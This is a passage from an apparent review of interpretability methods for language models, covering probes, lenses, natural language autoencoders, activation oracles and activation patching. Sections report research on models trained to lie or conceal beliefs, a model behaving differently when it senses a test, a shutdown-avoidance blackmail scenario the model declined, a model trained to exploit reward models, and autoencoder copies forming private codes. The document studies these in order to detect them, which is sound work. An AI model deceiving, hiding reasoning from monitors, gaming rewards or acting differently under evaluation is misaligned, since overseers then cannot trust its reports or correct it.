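The best-known case in which researchers followed a probe with an intervention is a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on 20 million random games to predict a legal next move. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4", with no board or rules, yet it chose an illegal move just 0.01% of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a version whose training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

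Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. This indicates that training had led the network to encode the board state in its activations, apparently in a non-linear form.

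To test whether the model used this board, the researchers edited it. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because information from before the edit would otherwise have restored the old board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For edited boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06.

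*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the model represents the Othello board linearly. Earlier probes had labelled discs as black or white, but the model instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% with colour labels.

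The colour labels failed because whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" depends on whose turn it is. Suppose the activation has a value of +1 along some direction when the disc on a square is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". A black disc gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc gives the reverse. Both colours average zero, so no linear probe can separate them along this direction. A non-linear probe can, by combining the value with whose turn it is. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher tested for the wrong variable.

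The linear code also made editing simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the stream, and the average error was 0.10. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction, and the average error was 0.02. Without an edit, the error was about 2.7 in both cases.

These results are strong evidence that the model uses the board, but they don't show that it uses only the board. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the layer where the probe could first read the whole board correctly. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board may be enough to predict them. Editing the model's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average error of 0.112, so the model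 probably uses both the board and a shortcut.

### Probes for deception

Barez and colleagues date the peak of probing for grammar and similar properties to 2016–2019. Much recent work instead trains probes to detect states that a language model may not state in its output, especially the intention to deceive. Researchers can compute the true Othello board after any sequence of moves, but nobody has a comparable rule for deception, and the results on deception are much less settled.

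Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested a common method on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two cases. They withheld the last five tokens from the probe, so it could not simply detect whether the statement was true. On ten other deception datasets, the probe's mean AUC was 0.689. Scores ranged from 0.984, when the model was plainly told to lie, to 0.374, when it was pressured to deny facts it had learned. At 0.374, the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

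The activations nevertheless contained the information. Linear probes trained separately on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Choosing a better instruction pair for each dataset after the fact raised the mean to 0.797, and across 2,000 probes the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deceptive intent takes several forms, each of which needs its own probe. The standard probe also flagged fiction and a truthful answer about a known software fault from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, which suggests that it was detecting something other than deception.

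The problem extends to models that learn to lie habitually through training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. A model hiding that belief uses feminine forms for the user when asked to translate into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The hidden belief appeared in the models' written reasoning, which gave the researchers some assurance that the denials were lies.

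The standard recipe reached a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.52 on the trained liars. A newer probe, which reads the activation as the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling something a lie, so part of the drop in accuracy probably comes from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary text.

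The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When a prompt, rather than training, made the model hide the user's gender, the standard probe still did little better than chance, so it generalises poorly to this kind of lie. The newer probe scored 0.85 in that case, which suggests that the training caused its decline.

Such comparisons also depend on correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it or may repeat it by reflex, and in either case a probe that detects no lie is correct.

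Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, offer an explanation for why probes transfer poorly. They split the activations of Llama 3.1 8B into principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. The components a probe weighted most seemed to encode surface features of its training examples. When they restricted the probe to a small, well-chosen set of components, it did almost as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Finding that set without the new data is harder. A language model that chose components by inspecting examples closed 78% of the gap on a test about concealed insider trading, but only 25% on one about deliberate underperformance.

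*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000. The result held when the honest prompts were as long as the lying ones. Transfer between formats within a model family averaged 0.873. This is strong evidence of transfer between languages, but changing the language of a lie is a smaller step than changing the kind of lie. The model was also prompted to lie, so the probe may have detected the instruction to lie, which has the same meaning in every language.

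For monitoring, it may not matter whether a probe detects the instruction to lie, the intention or the effort of inventing a falsehood, as long as it flags lies accurately, but the difference matters for explaining why the model lied. Natarajan et al. and Cooney et al. measured detection in their main experiments and did not edit the directions their probes had found, so their results don't show whether those directions help cause the lie or only accompany it. The Othello researchers could answer the corresponding question because they knew from the game's rules exactly which moves an edited board should produce. The equivalent test for a deception probe would be to shift the activation towards "honest" and see whether the model gives the answer it had been concealing and whether the rest of what it says stays the same.

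## Translating internal states into words

A probe tests for one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance. An auditor who doesn't know what might be hidden in a model needs a method that describes an activation without requiring that choice. Several methods do this by using the language model's ability to turn activations into words.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U to the residual stream h_ℓ at an earlier layer ℓ:

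logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The logit lens describes an activation by its highest-scoring tokens. These tokens usually make sense in late layers but often don't in early ones, because an early layer may represent a concept along a different direction from the one in the unembedding matrix W_U. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the row of W_U for "France" is (0, 1), but an early layer represents France as (1, 0). If we ignore normalisation, the logit lens gives "France" a score of 0, even though the activation represents only France.

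The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, adds a linear map for each layer and trains it to match the model's final output. This makes early layers more predictive, but not necessarily easier to interpret. For the prompt "The capital of France is", an activation that represents "capital" and "France" is good evidence that the output will be "Paris", so the tuned lens can show "Paris" before the model has computed it.

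### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces the trained map with one calculated from the model's derivatives. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, they measure how fast each number in the final vector changes as each number in the activation changes. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later layers turn (x, y) into (x, x + y). The Jacobian then has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). It maps the early state (1, 0) to (1, 1), so "France" gets a score of 1.

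A change to an activation at position t can affect the final vector at t and at every later position t′. For each layer, the J-lens averages the Jacobians over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

Averaging over many prompts matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how the model is using a concept in that prompt. Strengthening the direction for France mainly promotes "Paris" when the next word should be a capital city, and "French" when it should be a language. Effects that occur in only a few contexts add little to the average. But in many contexts, a model that represents France is somewhat more likely to write "France" at some later point, so this effect remains after averaging.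 The top words are therefore those that the activation makes the model more likely to say in general, whether or not it says them in the current context.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, report that across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, the averaged map's top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. But on "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is...", the map ranked "Italy" first, although the word isn't in the prompt. Over that many layers, the effects of a change differ so much between prompts that most of the average cancels out, leaving only the few directions in which the effects are consistent across prompts.

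The lens can also show content that the model isn't about to write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers.

To test whether such directions affect the output, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens's output, and replacing its direction with the one for "Rugby" changed the model's answer to "Rugby". Similar swaps also change the model's answers to multi-step questions.

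### The J-space

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, called a J-lens vector. A model has more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of these vectors can reach every point in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of weighted sums that use at most k J-lens vectors and no negative weights, where k is typically no more than 25.

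The J-space is a collection of cones, one for each choice of k J-lens vectors. Despite its name, it is not a subspace, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its members and the negative of each. Adding two points that each use 25 different J-lens vectors can give a point that needs 50, and reversing a J-lens vector requires a negative weight.

An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this component accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers split concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder, then used each part to replace the item the model was about to name with another. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space component and 5% with the remainder, although both changes were the same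 size.

The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so they were likely to have some advantage. More surprisingly, the rest of each vector had little effect, even though it made up about 93% of the variance.

### Where the lens fails

The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to express can appear only through related words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach by deriving a direction from the text of a candidate phrase and comparing that direction with the activation.

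The lens can also miss information that the model uses. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared among the top words only if the question was about when the events took place. A word's absence is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the corresponding property.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical explanation. Let f be the function that takes an activation h to the average of the final vectors that follow it. If activations have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

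average of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit to f. For example, let f(h) = h² for a single number h. If h is Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 6. If h has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average derivative is 2 but the least-squares slope is 4.

The J-lens has two sources of error. The later layers are not linear, and activations are not exactly Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger in layers further from the output.

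This result does not remove the difference between the J-lens and regression methods such as the tuned lens, because it treats the final vectors as a function of h alone. In a transformer, they also depend on activations at other positions, which correlate with h. Regression coefficients reflect those correlations, unlike a derivative that holds the other activations fixed.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. When they built the lens from only the top 20% of pairs, an expected intermediate concept ranked in the top ten at an average of 22.1 places, up from 18.7.

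False positives are harder to rule out because the lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any activation, so some word always comes first, even if the activation represents nothing a word could express. Wang and Reid saw this in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final layer produced punctuation throughout the first three passes, while lenses aimed at the end of each pass produced meaningful words from the second pass onwards. Two of their other results disappeared when they replaced a simple list of the top eight words with a sparse decomposition. A word in the lens's output is a good reason to form a hypothesis, which then needs to be tested separately.

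### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to write full descriptions instead. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

- The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes four or five short passages about it.
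- The reconstructor receives only this text and produces a vector ĥ.

Both train to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a better reconstruction. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

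where h̄ is the mean activation. If the two averages are 0.15 and 0.5, the FVE is 0.7.

This objective does not require readable text, and in early experiments some runs began producing gibberish while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those summaries. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in three Claude models.

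On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the original prompt would probably do well on all five, so these tests don't show that the descriptions contain any information beyond what is in the prompt.

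An experiment with a poem gives stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and "carrots" to "cheese"), used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

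The method has also helped researchers find a fault in training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began. This led them to training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. In one simulation, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. It declined without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but the method translated one of the model's internal states as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

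To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if a grader found a reference to testing in any of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of responses met this criterion in a test of destructive coding, in which the model never voiced suspicion. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

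These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, 26% of responses would count as aware. The difference between benchmarks and ordinary use is more informative, because the rule was the same for both.

The researchers also tried to change the model's awareness directly. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised the measure, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though some differences were within the noise.

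Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the activations differ between tests and real use, but weaker evidence that they represent a belief about being tested.

The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long.

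### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions make false claims about the prompt "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description got the topic right but named a source the passage never mentions. General themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more often correct than isolated ones.

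Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective allows such errors because a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Suppose a description of the France prompt adds that the previous question was about Spain, when there was no previous question. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same vector with or without this detail, training does almost nothing to remove it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests a publicly released autoencoder that describes Qwen-2.5-7B's activations in words, then reconstructs the activations from those descriptions. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced individual claims in the descriptions with false ones, one at a time, and only about 2% of the 1,517 replacements noticeably changed the reconstruction.

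The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive. A claim can also be true even if the reconstruction doesn't depend on it, so the 2% isn't an accuracy rate. Still, the low share means that a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that the details are right.

To measure accuracy exactly, Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial texts with known contents. When a probe could read a fact perfectly from the activation, the autoencoders' descriptions stated it correctly 44 to 96% of the time, depending on the training run. For facts that a probe could read only partly, the rate was 15 to 26%. The descriptions also included claims about facts that the activation could not contain, and these were correct no more often than chance but sounded as confident as the others.

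In all five runs with standard training, the two copies also developed private codes, in which false statements carried information the reconstructor could use. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of these statements.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders and found little sign of them, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. However, this check would miss a code made of false facts, because if "mirror" stands for "lamp", the French word for mirror can too. Training a second reconstructor independently, as Dingeto did, is a better test.

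### Activation oracles

A researcher with a specific question may prefer to ask it directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. The prompt to such an oracle contains placeholder tokens, a question such as "Is this statement true?", and the number of the layer that the activations came from. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation v to the oracle's own state h at a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

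h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The oracle was trained on about a million examples to answer questions about hidden instructions to the model, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that concealed information. In one test, the model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

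Oracles often guess wrong and rarely signal doubt, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change scores by 10%. They also found made-up details harder to spot in oracles' answers than in autoencoder descriptions, because an oracle can base a plausible answer on the question. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to reduce vagueness and invention by using better conversational data and activations from several layers and positions.

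### Whose knowledge the words express

A description of an activation can be correct without revealing anything about the internal processing of the model under study. The model writing the description may recover the prompt from the activation and then answer from its own knowledge. An activation from "The capital of France is" could lead it to write "Paris" even if the model under study had not learned what the capital was.

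In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested describers, which are language models that put activations into words, on questions about facts such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. A Llama describer trained to answer questions about activations was right 64% of the time on average. The same language model also scored 64% when given the original prompt instead of activations. The researchers then reconstructed the prompt from the activations and answered from the reconstruction, which worked about as well on most tasks. Questions like these therefore cannot show whether a describer reports anything beyond the prompt.

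Li and colleagues then trained the target model on biographies of fictional people, so that the describer could not already contain the answers. They asked about six attributes, such as country and favourite food. The table gives the trained describer's average accuracy.

| Attributes | Target model learned them | Describer learned them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the person's name | Yes | No | 33% |
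| Shuffled between people | Yes | No | 3.5% |
| Invented | Yes | No | 0% |
| Invented, few options | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Invented, few options | No | Yes | 27% |

The describer did reasonably well only when the answer could be guessed from the name. In the last two rows, its accuracy was no higher when the target model had learned the facts than when it hadn't. Some correct answers in both cases may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. The activations may also have contained little information about the attributes, since a linear probe averaged only 25% accuracy when the target model had learned the facts.

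Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with shuffled attributes and got a more favourable result. Their oracles had not trained on the biographies, and the prompt gave only a name. The open models' accuracy was about 14%, compared with 5% without oracle training. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Together with the results on secret words, this shows that a describer can extract information that neither it nor the prompt contains. But a reader can't tell from an individual answer whether the information came from the activation.

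The same doubt applies to one of the main results for natural language autoencoders. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which it had learned about from fabricated research documents. An automated auditor that couldn't search the training data discovered this motive 12 to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and under 3% of the time without one. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its explanations may have come from what it had already learned from the documents.

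The verbaliser's descriptions did depend on the activations it received. They mentioned reward models when the activations came from just before the model's midpoint, but not when the activations came from two-thirds of the way through. The verbaliser's memory may even be useful to an auditor, because it comes from the audited model. But that memory is not evidence that the model used the knowledge to produce a particular answer.

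A copy of Opus 4.6 used as a verbaliser might recognise SWE-bench from an activation about a software bug, even if the original model had not done so at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser can draw its own inferences, but argue that a single activation gives it less information than a whole transcript would.

A describer that lacks the knowledge in question would be a better control. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral model to describe Llama's activations, it scored at most 20% on any of the six tasks. However, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model described the activations of larger models better than verbalisers built from those models did.

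## Measuring the causal effect of an internal state

An accurate description of an activation does not show whether the activation affects the output. The main test is activation patching, also called interchange intervention, which replaces the activation's value with the one it takes on another input.

### One patch, step by step

To find components that distinguish France from Italy in "The capital of France is", a researcher would:

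1. Choose a second prompt, "The capital of Italy is", and a component, such as the MLP block in layer 20 at the country's position.
2. Run the model on the Italian prompt and save the block's output.
3. Run the model on the French prompt, overwrite the block's output with the saved one, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the result with an ordinary run on the French prompt.

Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 6 on the French prompt, −4 on the Italian one and 1 after the patch. The patch moved the difference by 5 of the 10 points that separate the two prompts, so its effect is 50%. The researcher then repeats the test on other components.

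A patch can detect only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a capital, so a component that detects English would give nearly the same output on both, and patching it would change little. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that translating the prompt would locate components that track its language, and asking for a different property would locate those that select the property.

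Every test needs its own run of the model. In Nadaf's work on reward models, patching all 64 attention and MLP parts took about 30 minutes per pair of answers, while calculating their contributions took about 10 seconds. Gradient methods can approximate many patches at once, but less reliably.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Replacing a component's output changes the final sum directly, and it also changes what later components add. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate these effects using definitions from causal inference. Let z be the component's ordinary output and z′ its replacement. Let m be the ordinary outputs of the other components, and m′ their outputs after the replacement. If Y is the model's score, then

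total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)

direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)

indirect effect = Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m)

Suppose component A adds 1 to a score, and a later component B adds 2 minus 0.7 times A's output. A researcher replaces A's output with 0.

| Run | A adds | B adds | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | |
| Total | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Direct | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.0 |
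| Indirect | 1 | 2 | 3.0 | +0.7 |

An ordinary patch measures the total effect. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the example is linear, but in a real network they may not.

Other studies apply these terms to the input instead of the component. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) treats a component as a mediator between prompt and output. It edits the prompt and measures how much of the resulting change in gender bias passes through the component, which is the prompt's indirect effect through that component. In McGrath and colleagues' terms, the same patch measures the component's total effect.

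### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can run in two directions. A researcher can remove information by inserting a state from a corrupted run, in which the model fails at a task, into a clean run, in which it succeeds. They can also restore information by inserting a clean state into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two directions can give different results.

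Suppose components A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run, and component C depends on them to produce the answer. If C acts as an OR gate, it produces the answer when at least one of them is on. If it acts as an AND gate, both must be on.

| Test | C = A OR B | C = A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone in the corrupted run | C works | C still fails |
| Remove A alone from the clean run | C still works | C fails |

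The results for B are the same. A researcher who only removes components would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the OR circuit, and one who only restores them would conclude the same about the AND circuit. Removal tests whether a state is necessary for the behaviour and restoration tests whether it is sufficient, so a state can pass either test and fail the other.

Removing A and B together would reveal the OR gate, but testing combinations is slow. A model with 64 parts has 2,016 pairs, and testing them all would take about 16 hours at the speed Nadaf reports. Testing every subset of n parts takes 2ⁿ runs, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution*.

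Whether restoring a state is sufficient also depends on what information has already reached it. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Removing either the head's output or the neuron's output prevents the completion. When the input is corrupted, restoring the neuron's output recovers the completion because that output already reflects what the head did. Restoring the head's output doesn't, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. A successful restoration therefore identifies a point that the necessary information passes through, but not all the components that produced it.

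### Choices that change the result

The first choice is what value to substitute for the original activation. Zero has no special meaning for most activations. If a head adds the same large vector on every prompt, setting its output to zero may badly damage the model, even though the head carries no information about the prompt. Substituting the head's average output preserves that vector, but the average may be a value the head never produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this objection to both zeros and averages. Values from other inputs avoid the problem for the component itself but give noisier results, so McGrath and colleagues averaged the results over 15 alternative prompts.

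A replacement can also be partial. Arora and colleagues give a component the value

α × (its computed output) + (1 − α) × (its output on the other input)

where α lies between 0 and 1. This lets them use gradient descent to learn which components most need to keep their own values.

The size of a component's effect also depends on how the output is measured. Suppose only "Paris" and "Rome" are possible, and a component raises the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome" by 2. If the difference was −1, the probability of "Paris" rises from 27% to 73%. If it was 4, the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Accuracy is cruder still, because all the credit goes to whichever component moves the right answer into first place.

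Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the logit difference, although it can also mislead. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so any damage that makes the model less certain lowers that answer's logit, which looks like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately can reveal this.

The third choice is how far the change may spread. An ordinary patch affects every later component that uses the replaced output. Path patching sends the new value to one chosen component and the old value to all the others. This can distinguish two circuits that an ordinary patch cannot. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A also affects the output directly, and B amplifies or reduces the result. Patching only the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second circuit, and that change is A's direct effect.

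### Causal tracing

An influential early use of patching tried to find where a language model recalls facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 facts that it could complete correctly. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
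2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset one state, the residual stream at one token and layer, to its clean value. Later layers then compute as usual.

The average probability of the correct answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points when calculated from unrounded values. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 regained 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. States just before the prediction also had large effects, as expected, but the strong effect so early in the prompt surprised the researchers.

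Restoring the output of a single MLP block or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, this regained up to 6.6 points for MLP blocks but only 1.6 for attention layers. This suggests the effect comes from a range of MLP blocks rather than one.

They also tested how the restored state produced its effect by restoring a state at the subject's last token while holding the later MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The early states therefore seem to act through the MLP blocks in the middle layers. Holding attention fixed instead did not produce this pattern.

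The overall pattern was similar in models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, but it didn't hold for every fact. In "Windows Media Player", for example, the important token was "Windows" rather than the last one. Researchers have since largely moved away from corrupting prompts with noise. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can sometimes recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker.

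### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP blocks recall facts about a subject and that attention then copies them to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing a matrix in one MLP block. The new matrix W′ satisfies

W′k = v

where k is the block's internal vector for a subject such as the Space Needle, and v is an output chosen to make the model answer "Paris". Among the matrices that satisfy this equation, ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for other subjects. On one benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

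In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect, as they should if tracing shows where a model stores a fact. They edited 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. In layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

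The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact. The layer explained much less of the variance in these tests, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

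This is strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. It also means that a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, since edits to other layers work almost as well.

However, the result is consistent with causal tracing measuring its own quantity correctly. Tracing identifies states that carry a fact when the model runs with its existing weights, whereas editing experiments test which weights can be changed to produce a different answer. An edit to one layer may add enough information about Paris to outweigh what other layers add about Seattle, so it can succeed even in a layer that never stored the original fact. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a given fact, which fits the finding that many layers are editable.

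Hase and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on short English statements, so their result may not extend to larger models or to other kinds of knowledge.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component from a language model, later components often make up for part of the loss. This self-repair makes important components look less important than they are, much as turning off one of two active inputs to an OR gate leaves its output unchanged.

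McGrath and colleagues measured how later layers compensate when an earlier layer's output is replaced, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often added more to the leading answer's logit, and late MLP blocks, which normally reduce that logit, reduced it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that had added 1 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.3.

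One earlier explanation for self-repair was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain their result.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text, across several families of models. They define

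self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly across tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of this repair requires no backup component. Removing an output usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S is the original divisor and S′ the new one, then

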